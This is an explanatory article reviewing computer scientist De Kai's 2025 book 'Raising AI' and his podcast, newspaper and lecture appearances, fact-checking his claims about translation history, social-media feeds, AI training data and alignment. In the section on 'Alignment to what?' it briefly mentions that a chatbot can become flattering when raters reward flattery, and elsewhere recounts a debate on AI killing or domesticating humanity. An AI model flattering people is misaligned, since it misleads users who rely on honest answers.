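# De Kai's 2025 interviews, podcasts and public talks on "Raising AI"

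## De Kai, the book and the record of his 2025 appearances

De Kai is a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) who has worked since the 1980s on machines that learn human languages. His surname is Wu, but he uses only his given name professionally. MIT Press published his book *Raising AI* on 3 June 2025. In it he argues that AI systems learn by imitating the people around them, so everyone who uses them is in effect raising them. He spent the following months making that argument on podcasts, to a newspaper and to live audiences. Only one of these appearances has a full transcript, and three have little record beyond a ticket page, so what he said can be reported in much more detail for some than for others.

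### From Berkeley to a web translator

De Kai earned a degree in computer engineering at the University of California, San Diego, in 1984 and went on to a PhD at Berkeley. His doctoral work grew out of the Unix Consultant, which HKUST describes as one of the seminal programs for conversing with a computer in ordinary language. Its builders wrote by hand the rules it used to understand questions. De Kai told the podcast Secure Talk in 2025 that he saw within a week of joining the group that this would never scale, because nobody could write down everything a person might talk about. He wanted the machine to work with probabilities. By his account, transcribed in Strike Graph's *The AI Creator's Confession* (2025), almost the whole field was against him, because AI researchers then relied on logic and disliked anything to do with real numbers.

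He joined HKUST in 1992, after a postdoctoral fellowship in Toronto. Hong Kong was still British, and he says its small English-speaking elite and Chinese-speaking public could barely understand each other. He saw translation as a use of AI that would clearly do good. The city also had an ideal supply of examples in its Legislative Council's transcripts, which were kept in both languages.

In 1995 he launched a web service called Silc. In *Linguist Teaches Machines the Mysteries of Language*, a profile for the South China Morning Post, Wang (2012) credits Silc with the first web translations from English to Chinese and explains how such a program learns. It starts with no knowledge of either language and processes millions of sentences from the transcripts, with the English beside the Chinese. If "government building" appears thousands of times in the same stretches of text as one particular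 Chinese phrase, the program treats the two as probably having the same meaning. It builds its own dictionary from billions of such patterns, and researchers occasionally correct mistakes. Wang put the accuracy of De Kai's early systems at 86 to 96 per cent, without saying how he measured it.

Word order was harder, because Chinese and English arrange their sentences differently. De Kai's answer, which he dates to 1995, was a mathematical model called inversion transduction grammar. It splits a sentence and its translation into two matching chunks each, then keeps splitting those chunks down to the words. At every split, the two halves either keep their order or swap. The model allows 22 of the 24 possible orders for four chunks, but it rules out the overwhelming majority for long sentences, which leaves the computer far fewer to search. Later papers that De Kai lists on his HKUST page report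 that the orders it keeps cover nearly all the ways real translations rearrange who did what to whom.

De Kai's company, iSilk, ran the translator as a free Chinese-English web portal. Dürst used it as a working example of translation in both directions in *The WWW Helps Machine Translation*, a 1999 talk for the body that sets web standards. According to the South China Morning Post's *Translation software developer opts for business of licensing of technology*, iSilk gave up the portal and turned to licensing its software to other sites, beginning with Hongkong.com.

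There is stronger evidence than the portal for his standing among researchers. In December 2011 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society in the field, chose him as one of its 17 founding fellows for his work on machine translation and inversion transduction grammar. He also holds a research post at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and is an independent director of The Future Society, a think tank on AI ethics and policy. In 2019 he sat on Google's short-lived AI ethics council.

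### The claim about Google Translate

Publicity for the book leads with a bigger credential. The Commonwealth Club's listing for *Raising AI*, one of his San Francisco talks, says that his translator "spawned Google Translate, Yahoo Translate, and Microsoft Bing Translator". De Kai (2025) makes the same claim, with the same verb, in the preface to *Raising AI*. Even a hostile review on the forum LessWrong, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, repeats it without question.

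Google's history suggests a different origin for its translator. The company used to license rule-based translation software from Systran. Franz Och, who built up Google's translation team, began with statistical systems he already had, including one for Chinese. In *Statistical machine translation live*, Och (2006) announced a public version for Arabic and English, and by October 2007 his team had replaced Systran's software, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). Neither account mentions De Kai or Silc. The claim is weaker still for Yahoo, whose Babel Fish ran on Systran's technology, the rule-based approach De Kai had set out to replace. Neither account covers the origins of Microsoft's translator, so that part of the claim rests on the word of De Kai and his publicists.

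He was certainly early, and he was building the kind of system that Google later adopted, one that learns from human translations. But IBM researchers had built statistical translation between French and English by about 1990, using the Canadian parliament's transcripts, and De Kai claims on his own page to have been first only with "very different languages" such as Chinese and English. His fellowship is good evidence that he influenced the field, but not that Google's engineers took over his program or his models. When HKUST announced the fellowship, it called the 1995 service a "predecessor" of Google Translate, which is fair as a statement about dates. Neither Och's account nor Xconomy's supports the word "spawned". By 2026 the agency Speakers Connect was using "laying the groundwork for", which is easier to defend.

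Podcast hosts made even stronger claims. The AI Download billed him as "one of the original architects behind Google Translate", and Strike Graph introduced him as having helped build both Google Translate and Siri. In the Strike Graph interview, De Kai makes a much more modest claim about Siri, saying that his student group at Berkeley built one of the "great granddaddies" of such assistants.

### Artificial children

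De Kai argues that AIs are much more like children than like the slaves or gods people tend to imagine. He regards both pictures, the AI as a tool like any other and the AI as a god that may one day turn on us, as leftovers from the twentieth century. He says the systems behind a person's YouTube, Reddit and Netflix watch that person all day, imitate what they see and want approval. They then carry what they have learned back into society, where they have more influence than almost any human. According to Penguin Random House's marketing for the book, 8 billion humans now share their cultures with perhaps 800 billion of these artificial children, who have been growing up for ten to twenty years and are now "tweens". De Kai thinks hardly anyone has been raising them, and he asks each reader, "How's your parenting?"

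The 800 billion figure is 8 billion people multiplied by about a hundred AIs each. It counts YouTube's software as a separate child for every viewer, although viewers share a system that keeps a record on each of them. The figure means little as a count of independent minds, but the metaphor can work without it.

De Kai was comparing machines with children long before the book. In Wang's 2012 profile, he made a technical point with the comparison, saying that feeding a computer only English sentences is like "tying a child to a chair, blindfolding the child", because real children learn words by matching them to the things around them. By 2019 he was using it to make a moral point. In the online magazine dotmagazine, De Kai (2019) predicted that AIs would pick up their values from people as children do, and added, "We, all of us, are the training data." At the time, he planned to call the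 book *Artificial Children*.

Training data means the text, clicks, ratings and other records from which an AI system learns. Silc's training data was the Legislative Council's transcripts. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a text and being adjusted when its predictions are poor. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns this way from a very large amount of text, and its maker then trains it further to answer the way the maker wants. A recommendation algorithm picks the next video or post in a feed, and it learns from what this user and others have clicked on, watched or skipped. De Kai's "children" include both kinds of system, but people's behaviour affects them differently. A click can change what a recommendation algorithm shows the same person next, whereas a sentence typed into a chatbot changes the underlying model only if the company later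 chooses to train on it.

### The appearances

The interviews began on publication day with Secure Talk, a podcast from the compliance software company Strike Graph. The launch party in Brooklyn followed two days later, advertised for seven in the evening in POWERHOUSE Arena's *Book Launch* (2025). At HKUST, De Kai spoke to a reporter for the South China Morning Post's *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for ‘parenting’ AI*. In the autumn he spoke to more than 200 people at Georgetown University in Washington, according to the university's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to ‘Parent’ Artificial Intelligence Responsibly*. The date of that talk comes from the Center for Digital Ethics' *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer De Kai speaks at Georgetown* (2025). The last event of the year in the table is a conversation with Ina Fried, chief technology correspondent at the news site Axios, which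 San Francisco Public Library's *Author* (2025) announced for November.

The notes for The AI Download have a 2025 copyright line but no day or month, and Team Human's *De Kai* has no date. For the other podcasts, the table gives the release date, which may be later than the date of the conversation.

| Date (2025) | Appearance | Host or venue | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Secure Talk podcast | Justin Beals, Strike Graph | Full transcript and show notes |
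| 5 June | Book launch | POWERHOUSE Arena, Brooklyn | Event listing |
| June | Newspaper interview | South China Morning Post, at HKUST | Article with direct quotations |
| 17 July | Talk with Camille Crittenden of the University of California | Commonwealth Club, San Francisco | Event listing |
| 4 and 11 August | AI and You podcast, in two parts | Peter Scott | Audio and show notes |
| September | Artificiality Institute podcast | Helen and Dave Edwards | Audio and show notes |
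| September | Dov Baron's podcast | Dov Baron | Audio and show notes |
| 15 October | Talk and panel | Gaston Hall, Georgetown University | University news story with direct quotations |
| 12 November | Conversation with Ina Fried | San Francisco Public Library | Event listing |
| Day and month unknown | The AI Download podcast | Shira Lazar | Audio and show notes |
| Undated | Team Human podcast, episode 325 | Douglas Rushkoff | Audio and brief show notes |

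A transcript is the best of these for establishing what De Kai said, because it separates his words from the host's. On Secure Talk, Beals opens with a monologue that already mentions the 800 billion AIs and the "unparented tweens", and a hurried reader could easily attribute all of it to De Kai. Transcripts do contain errors. This one has "a syllomar" for Asilomar, the Californian conference centre that gave its name to a well-known set of AI principles, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on a single odd word.

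Show notes are the host's summary and usually an advertisement as well. Strike Graph's title for the Secure Talk episode puts the sentence "I Built Google Translate to Unite People" in quotation marks, and the notes include a warning of "competitive extinction within five years" for organisations that ignore AI governance. De Kai says neither of these things in the transcript. The notes for The AI Download, which shorten his name to "Kai" at one point, have no transcript to check them against. They are decent evidence that he and Lazar talked about AI therapists and the energy use of current models, but they don't reliably show what he thinks about either, so someone would have to listen to the audio to find out.

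Newspaper and university articles fall in between. Words in quotation marks are probably his, though a reporter selected and cut them. The paraphrases call for more caution. The South China Morning Post, for example, puts his PhD work in the early 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with a first degree in 1984. Georgetown's story mixes lines from the talk with lines from a separate interview, and the university was writing about its own event. Secondhand summaries are less reliable still. The technology site tech360.tv attributes a warning about "artificial sociopaths" to him, but the phrase should not be treated as his unless it also appears in an interview or his own writing.

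An event listing shows what a venue planned and whom it invited, but not what anyone said or whether the event took place. POWERHOUSE Arena's description is Penguin Random House's text word for word, so it isn't independent evidence about the book. The San Francisco library warned visitors that it might film the conversation with Fried, so a recording may exist.

The paperback followed in June 2026. De Kai also writes a free newsletter under the book's title. Reletter's directory entry from that month, *Raising AI by De Kai*, lists 11 issues, the most recent of which is a response to Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. He has continued to give interviews, including The Developing Life Podcast's *Are we Teaching AI the Wrong Things?*, whose notes repeat the line about people being the training data. Chirag Shah's 2026 book, also called *Raising AI*, is a different work.

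## What he told podcasts about language models, feeds and danger

De Kai's warnings about AI start from his own work. When Beals asked him on Secure Talk whether he had ever built a technology he regretted, he answered, "I sort of have." He had taken up machine translation because he thought misunderstanding led to conflict, which frightened him. He was a theoretical physicist's son who grew up in and out of the Fermilab particle physics laboratory and worried about nuclear war. About ten years before the interview, he realised that social media, news feeds and search engines were using the same kinds of machine learning as his translation work to decide what people saw. He thought they were splitting people into groups that no longer heard each other. In Strike Graph's transcript he calls this his "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

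The comparison probably overstates his part in it, because recommendation algorithms have their own history. By the mid-1990s researchers were building programs that suggested news articles or music based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. Those programs shared with Silc the general idea of learning from examples, but they didn't need a model of Chinese word order. De Kai doesn't quite accept the blame either. He tells Beals that the problem lies in how companies deploy these methods, much as nuclear physics can serve good or terrible ends.

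### How a feed turns people against each other

He gives Beals only parts of his explanation of how a feed's choices lead, step by step, to hatred. The rest is in the book and in two talks from the same year.

A feed shows someone perhaps 50 or 100 items a day and leaves out billions. In chapter 13 of *Raising AI*, De Kai calls the software that makes this choice an "algorithmic censor". He says he means no moral judgement by it, since nobody could sort through the whole internet alone. He worries that users never find out what they missed. Companies train the software to hold attention, because attention sells advertising, so it favours material that provokes people. It also favours material they are unlikely to dismiss, which tends to be whatever they already agree with. His example is Caolan Robertson, a British video maker whom organisations such as InfoWars hired to draw in viewers.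 Robertson soon learned that YouTube promoted controversial videos over duller, better-balanced ones.

Much of what gets through is what De Kai calls neginformation, true information that misleads by leaving out crucial context. In *How Partial Truths Are A Threat To Democracy*, a TEDx talk in Klagenfurt, Austria, De Kai (2025) describes a video of a dozen people beating and kicking a couple. The viewer is horrified, but the clip omits the previous 20 seconds, in which the couple fired guns at an unarmed crowd.

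De Kai derives the term from a two-by-two grid. In chapter 12 of *Raising AI*, he criticizes a popular scheme by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan that sorts bad information into three types: falsehoods shared innocently, falsehoods shared to do harm, and genuine information shared to do harm. He argues that this mixes two separate questions, whether the content is false or merely partial, and whether the person sharing it is malicious or merely careless. The scheme omits one of the four combinations, the partial truth that an ordinary person passes on without checking. In the talk, he calls this person "Uncle Mike". Neither fact-checkers nor people looking for bad actors can catch him, because what he shares is true and he means no harm.

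The first version of a story that people hear gives them a frame, and they interpret later facts to fit it. De Kai calls this anchoring, although psychologists usually use the word more narrowly, for effects such as an irrelevant number's influence on a later estimate. His example on Secure Talk is the "war on drugs". Once people think of drug policy as a war, they want to win it and don't think to ask who the enemy is or how it could surrender. Belief perseverance then keeps the frame in place, because changing a settled belief takes a lot of evidence. He says that challenging the frame often makes people hold it more firmly, through the "backfire effect".

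By this stage each group knows little about the others. De Kai told his audience at Georgetown University that people fear what they don't know, and that fear turns into anger and hatred, then demonization and finally dehumanization.

A program that tracks which posts keep people scrolling will exploit their biases even if it has no understanding of psychology. In the TEDx talk, De Kai says that AIs predict these biases unconsciously, although his frequent statement that they "can predict" a particular bias makes it sound as if they were plotting.

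### How well the chain holds

Good evidence supports the part about partial truths. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) studied links about vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. They estimated that links fact-checkers had not flagged, many of them accurate news stories with alarming headlines, did 46 times as much to put people off vaccination as flagged falsehoods. One of the most viewed was a newspaper report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination. A flagged falsehood did more damage per view, but the unflagged links did more harm overall because far more people saw them. So De Kai is right about volume, at least in this case, but wrong to say that a partial truth generally misleads more than a lie. He is also wrong that the problem had no name before his, since Wardle herself had listed "misleading content" and "false context"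 as kinds of misinformation in 2017.

Evidence for the backfire effect has weakened since a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made it famous. They gave people a mock news article about Iraq and weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who also read a correction saying that Iraq had not had such weapons became more likely to believe that it had. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tried to produce the effect on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and no correction backfired. In 2021 Nyhan wrote that other researchers and journalists had exaggerated his finding. He concluded that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement often fades as people go back to hearing the old claim from politicians and media they trust.

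De Kai's argument doesn't need the backfire effect, because belief perseverance and a steady supply of one-sided material would be enough to support it. But he shouldn't say the effect "often kicks in". If it did, showing people the missing context would make matters worse, and the balanced feeds he wants would have little point.

How much feeds contribute to hatred is less clear. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. After three months, their political attitudes were no less polarised than those of users with the ordinary feed. A companion experiment cut the content Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also with no measurable effect on their attitudes. But Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect when they re-ranked the feeds of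 about 1,250 X users during the 2024 campaign. Users shown fewer posts hostile to the other party felt about two points warmer towards it on a hundred-point scale, and those shown more felt colder by a similar amount.

A two-point change in ten days isn't trivial, and none of these experiments could measure the effect of ten or twenty years of feeds on a whole society. But they suggest that hostile content matters more than a lack of opposing views, which fits poorly with an explanation based mainly on what people don't see.

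### Counting the children

The total of 800 billion AIs depends on De Kai's remark to Beals that everyone has "at least a hundred". He names seven, those of YouTube, Reddit, Netflix, Apple, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and says the list goes on. Beals reaches the same total by counting devices instead of people.

The multiplication assumes that everyone alive is online. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that about 6 billion people were online in 2025. At a hundred AIs per user, which is itself a guess, the total would be 600 billion.

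The bigger difficulty is that many users share the same software. In a 2016 paper, YouTube's engineers described two neural networks that serve all its viewers, one that narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates and another that ranks them. Only the inputs differ from viewer to viewer, such as the videos a person has watched and their searches. If each product counts once, the world has thousands of these systems, or perhaps millions, instead of hundreds of billions.

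De Kai could fairly reply that a feed behaves differently for each person, and that this behaviour is what people live with. But counting each person's feed separately affects his metaphor. Describing them as eight hundred billion children implies that every household is raising its own. A shared network is closer to one child with billions of parents, most of whom will never notice what any other parent does.

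### Parlor tricks and 15 million words

Despite his talk of giant influencers, De Kai is not very impressed by large language models. He tells Beals that what they do is still in many ways "parlor tricks", and "more like artificial stupidity than artificial intelligence at this point". He says they memorise so much that they can often regurgitate the right response, but adds that this is "going to change very fast". According to tech360.tv, he has also warned against assuming that AI will stay like ChatGPT.

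His evidence is how much text the models need. Beals cites the book's estimate that a four-year-old has heard about 15 million words, and that a language model needs the square of that number to reach a similar command of language. De Kai agrees, and says he is only trying to give "a sense of order of magnitude". He says that if he had to repeat something to one student the square of the number of times he said it to the others, he wouldn't call that student the brightest in the class.

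The figure for children is reasonable. The blog Babies Learning Language (2023) gives a lower estimate of about 100,000 words a month for children whose families speak to them little, or nearly 5 million by the age of four. Its higher estimate is 200 million words by the age of 20, which would be 40 million by four at a steady rate.

De Kai's number, the square of 15 million, is 225 trillion words, which is too high. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and Meta reported more than 30 trillion for Llama 4, including images and video. A token is a word or a piece of one, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word. Qwen3's total is about 27 trillion words, an eighth of De Kai's number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not publish totals for the models they were selling at the time.

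Squaring is an odd way to make the comparison because the answer depends on the unit. Counting the child's words in thousands before squaring changes the result from 225 trillion words to 225 billion. A ratio avoids this problem. Qwen3 was trained on nearly two million times as many words as the four-year-old had heard.

The gap is still enormous, and it has grown. Frank (2023), writing in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, puts the training data for GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, at 500 billion tokens, or about 25,000 times what De Kai's four-year-old has heard. This fits the estimate in Nautilus that children need four to five orders of magnitude less language than GPT-3 did. De Kai is therefore right on his main point, that children learn language from far less of it than language models do.

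The implications for intelligence are less clear. A word count leaves out that children also see and handle the things people talk about, and that the adults around them are trying to teach them. The model also learns more from its trillions of words than a four-year-old's English, including dozens of languages, computer code and a good deal of law and medicine. Needing more examples makes a system an inefficient learner, but it doesn't show how well the system can think once it has learned.

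### System 1 and System 2

De Kai's other account of what is missing uses a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. On Secure Talk, De Kai says that people do at least 90 per cent of their thinking with System 1. He links System 2 to the logic-based AI of the 1970s and 1980s, which he set out to replace as a student. He doesn't go on to call language models System 1 machines or predict that AI will combine the two systems.

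De Kai's diagnosis of language models is available only in show notes, so any of the phrases quoted here might be the host's. According to the Artificiality Institute's summary of its podcast, language models work mainly through "artificial autism", meaning brilliant pattern matching without reflective or critical thought. The notes for AI and You mention seeing AI as "neuro-atypical". The notes for The AI Download come closest to a forecast, with the suggestion that leaner and smarter AI could soon replace "big dumb" transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models.

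He does seem to make the comparison with neurodivergence, though. Mindplex's review, *We are the training data*, reports that the book likens AIs to idiot savants, who have exceptional skills but lack adult judgement. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* objects that the term is outdated and offensive. The comparison is also poor psychology, because autistic people reflect and reason critically like anyone else and don't obviously rely more on System 1. In 2016 Mark Brosnan and colleagues reported that autistic people leaned further towards deliberate reasoning than others, although later work found no difference.

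De Kai's technical diagnosis was already becoming outdated when he spoke. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. These models try an approach, detect mistakes and start again, which looks a lot like System 2. They are still language models predicting one token after another, so the slow thinking developed from the fast kind, without a return to hand-written rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did use the older kind of logic. In July 2024 it solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by pairing a learned model with a program that checks every step of a proof.

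By late 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades. They couldn't have memorised those proofs, because none existed, so De Kai's caveat about fast change has held up much better than his "parlor tricks" remark. The models were still less dependable on open-ended work, where no program can check the answer, so his complaint about judgement has held up better than his complaint about memorising.

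De Kai also worries about what chatbots leave out. In chapter 13 he calls them "generative censors", because an answer includes only a tiny part of what the model was trained on. He describes this as choosing and remixing items from the training data, which is loose, since a model answering from memory has no documents to choose from. Still, readers can't see what is missing, and fluent prose makes them less likely to suspect an omission.

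### The translation mindset

De Kai instead wants AI that helps people see a question as others see it. He explains this to Beals with the parable of the blind men and the elephant. One feels a leg and says the animal is like a tree, while another feels the trunk and says it is like a snake. Each is partly right. De Kai sees real intelligence as the ability to move quickly between such partial views, a habit he calls a "translation mindset".

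People find this tiring, and De Kai thinks machines can help. He says he is lost without Google Maps, and asks why AI couldn't make up for our biases as it does for his sense of direction. In the book's preface, which the bookseller Porchlight reprints as *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, he says his research has moved from translating languages to translating cultures. The aim is what he calls cognitive empathy, which means deliberately taking the point of view of someone from another group, rather than feeling sympathy for them from one's own.

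There is some evidence that this can work. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for online chats, and gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested rewording their messages to show more understanding. The partners of people who had the assistant thought the conversations went better and became more willing to let the other side be heard. Participants' views on gun control didn't change, which is close to what De Kai is asking for.

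The parable has an obvious gap, which De Kai recognizes, because some views aren't partial truths. In the same chapter he asks readers how much opposing material a search engine should show someone who types in that climate change is a Chinese hoax, then asks the same about the flat Earth and Holocaust denial. He ends with a list of tests for what a feed should show, including whether a claim can be checked, whether it leaves out crucial context and what experts agree on. His translator therefore also has to judge claims, and people who distrust experts will distrust it.

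He also thinks of translation as the safe use of AI. He tells Beals he doesn't think anyone has called it dangerous in more than thirty years. It is among the most benign uses, but it can go wrong. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian builder after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

### Weapons

De Kai is so alarmed by division because of the weapons he thinks divided people will soon have. He told Beals these include fleets of drones that find their own targets, AI guidance for hypersonic missiles and, worst of all, engineered diseases, because "there's no place on the planet to run". He calls the combination "hyperpolarization accompanied by hyperweaponization" in *Chasing the Mirage of “Ethical” AI*. He expects humanity to destroy itself this way before any AI overlord could destroy it.

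He is firmest about biology, where he has the least support. According to the article, AI has already made engineered bioweapons "a living room technology". The preface puts their mass proliferation in the future and cites a 2024 study by the research institute RAND, which found no significant difference in workability between biological attack plans that teams made with and without a language model. The study used early models. In May 2025, less than two weeks before the Secure Talk episode came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon. The danger was growing, but making a pathogen still took laboratory skill and equipment that few households have.

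Drones are a better example of cheap weapons spreading, as the wars in Ukraine and Myanmar have shown, though people piloted most of the drones in those wars. The argument about weapons doesn't depend on feeds polarising whole countries. If a small group can kill on a large scale, it is enough for feeds to radicalise a few people, and experiments on average users provide very little evidence about that.

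### Four futures

Near the end of the interview, Beals asks what the future looks like if people raise AI well. De Kai answers by describing a debate at a meeting in Puerto Rico of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology. He remembers it taking place the year before COVID. The organisers put four people on stage to argue over what happens to humanity once AI matches all human abilities. AIs might kill us or keep us like pets or zoo animals. We might upload our minds and join them in a virtual world, or merge with them.

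De Kai argued for merging with AI, mostly by ruling out the alternatives. He said that nobody wants to be killed and that he has "a little bit higher aspirations" than life in a zoo. He sees uploading as copying how a person's brain behaves and then killing the person. He thinks merging has already begun, since he now leaves phone numbers to his phone instead of remembering them, which frees his mind for other things. He warns, though, that people should keep exercising their mental abilities as they do their bodies. He expects glasses to replace phones, and thinks neural implants that extend what people can do are a natural next step. In his view, people who refuse to merge could end up like communities that keep to nineteenth-century customs, and perhaps as pets.

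The four choices leave out some that many people would prefer, such as keeping powerful AI under human control or not building it. Merging doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the machine half could keep improving long after the human half had stopped. Merging also fits poorly with the rest of the interview. De Kai has just spent most of an hour explaining that the AIs in people's phones manipulate them without their noticing, and an implant from the same companies would be much harder to stop using than a phone.

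## What he told a newspaper and podcasts about company duties and regulation

De Kai talked more in 2025 about who should decide how AI develops than about what the law should say. The fullest record of his views is his June interview with the South China Morning Post, which quotes him directly on the rivalry between the United States and China. Several of his other points come from Gaston's (2025) summary of that interview on tech360.tv, *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges ‘Parenting’ Approach to Guide Artificial Intelligence Ethically*. The site uses AI to help present its news, so the summary is more reliable for the topics he discussed than for his wording. He had already made part of the argument in a New York Times essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Should A.I. accelerate?* (2023).

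### A changed climate instead of a race

De Kai told the newspaper that he would rather think of AI as "the AI climate change challenge" than as a contest between two countries. He called it "a change to the [social] climate that humanity is competing in". The newspaper added the word in brackets.

The race story affects policy. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast on US-China relations, plays a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the US "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Its host says the Trump administration often uses this framing to explain why it wants more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. Officials under President Biden had already adopted the idea, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They came to fear that human-level AI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would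 dominate for good, so they tried to slow China down by limiting its supply of chips.

If AI is more like a climate, the winner of the race also has to live with the results. That is a good reason to cooperate, but it doesn't remove the incentive to compete, and climate change is a discouraging model for cooperation. Each country gets the full benefit of its own cheap fuel but shares the damage with everyone else. Global emissions kept rising for decades after governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992.

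On Secure Talk, De Kai said that nothing in a million years of evolution had put "selection pressures" like today's on humanity, according to Strike Graph's transcript. He seems to mean that people have to adapt quickly to a new environment, which would explain why his remedies are mostly cultural. He may not have treaties in mind.

The comparison also raises the awkward question of who should adapt. A 2017 report by the environmental non-profit CDP traced 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 fossil fuel producers. BP helped to popularise the personal "carbon footprint" in the 2000s, and critics have long complained that it turned attention from oil companies to their customers. They could similarly complain that "How's your parenting?" turns attention from AI companies to their users.

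### "Alignment to what?"

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. According to Gaston, De Kai responds to it by asking "Alignment to what?" and points to the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

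De Kai explains his reasoning in the 2023 essay. People have argued for centuries, without agreeing, about how to weigh individual liberty against the collective good, or free speech against safety from harmful speech. He asks how anyone could align AI with the goals of all humanity when a handful of leaders at one company can't agree on their own. He thinks his colleagues miss this because they usually give a system an objective function, a formula that scores its performance, and the system adjusts itself to raise the score. This works for a program that looks for abnormal chest X-rays, where a doctor can say which answers were right. De Kai doubts that anyone could write such a formula for human values as a whole.

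The OpenAI crisis is a weaker example than he suggests. The board's stated complaint was about honesty, and people who share the same values can still disagree about whether to trust each other. The crisis is better evidence about power, since the staff's threat to leave decided the outcome. *Trusting machines*, an article from CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai, uses it to illustrate the limits of corporate governance.

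Others in the field had already taken up his question. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel, then at DeepMind, published a widely read paper that separated the technical problem of getting values into a machine from the question of which values to choose. He argued that choosing them requires principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. The technical problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the values. For example, a company that wants an honest chatbot can end up with a flattering one because the people who rate its answers during training like being flattered.

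In the essay, De Kai argued more clearly than he did in 2025 that companies should slow the deployment of algorithms that serve one conspiracy theory after another, and speed up work on AI that calms people down. Separating the two is more useful than arguing over whether AI as a whole should go faster or slower. His own project was a program that checks facts and then rewords the text to reduce readers' biases. But someone still has to decide which wording is biased, which raises the same question he had put to everyone else.

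### Asimov's laws and metavalues

His answer to that question is to train AI on what he calls metavalues, or principles about values. Gaston's summary is the source for what he told the newspaper about metavalues and for his case against fixed rules. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1940s science fiction, require a robot to avoid harming people, to obey them unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself unless that would break either of the other laws. De Kai expects AI to outgrow rules like these because they will always have loopholes and contradictions.

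Asimov would have agreed, since he built his plots on the failures of his robots' rules. In "Runaround" (1942), a man casually orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The weak order and the robot's unusually strong rule of self-preservation balance at a certain distance from the pool, so the robot runs in circles around it. De Kai lost faith in hand-written rules as a student at Berkeley.

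This argument is about rules inside a machine and has little bearing on laws for companies. Rules have a use even inside a machine, because a designer might well prefer a crude rule where one clever exception could kill thousands of people. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies mainly on explained values and the model's judgement, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties.

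De Kai's example of a metavalue is the Golden Rule, which many cultures share in some form. But applying it starts with how one would want to be treated, and it is unclear what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. The model's makers would have to apply the rule on behalf of people, who want different things. The rule also doesn't specify who counts as "others". Reproductive rights are one of the disputes De Kai lists in his essay, and the philosopher R. M. Hare used a version of the Golden Rule in 1975 to argue against most abortions. Someone who thinks "others" includes only the pregnant woman can accept the rule just as sincerely and reach the opposite view.

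The other values in Gaston's summary are even more contentious. They include diversity, inclusion, open-mindedness, Enlightenment principles and a scientific outlook. De Kai evidently knows that people disagree about them, because the summary also mentions the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes and China's political censorship of AI training. In July 2025, a month after the interview, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy language models that build in "diversity, equity, and inclusion".

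A 2023 experiment gives some idea of how far people might agree. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants agreed on most of the principles, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. But two proposals about a trade-off that De Kai also lists, between the individual and the collective, failed because different groups of voters disagreed about them. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

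Metavalues may therefore narrow the question "Alignment to what?", but they don't answer it. People who disagree about gun control can often agree that a chatbot should describe both positions accurately. That agreement is useful, but it doesn't settle what the chatbot should do when it has to act on one of those positions.

Gaston ends by warning that AI unable to engage with diverse viewpoints would become "artificial sociopaths" with no capacity for empathy. The wording may not be De Kai's, but the idea fits his writing. *Giving A.I. Wisdom and Maturity* (Simanaitis, 2025) quotes Adrian Woolfson's review of De Kai's book in *Science*, which also describes current AIs as lacking introspection and empathy, and reports that De Kai wants to give them "artificial empathy".

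The empathy De Kai emphasises in the preface to *Raising AI* is cognitive empathy, the ability to work out how things look to someone else. Research on psychopathy, the condition closest to what most people mean by "sociopath", suggests that people who have it are often quite good at this, but they lack an emotional response to other people's distress. An AI system that understood everyone's point of view but didn't care what happened to them would be very good at manipulating people.

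### Engineers, lawmakers and everyone else

On Secure Talk, De Kai said it felt "a little bit wrong" to train legions of scientists and engineers who build powerful technology without thinking about its ethical consequences. He had made a similar argument in a 2019 South China Morning Post interview, *People need to wake up to dangers of AI*. There he blamed schools and universities for separating science from the humanities, so that engineers ignore the human consequences and humanities graduates can't see what the technology makes possible.

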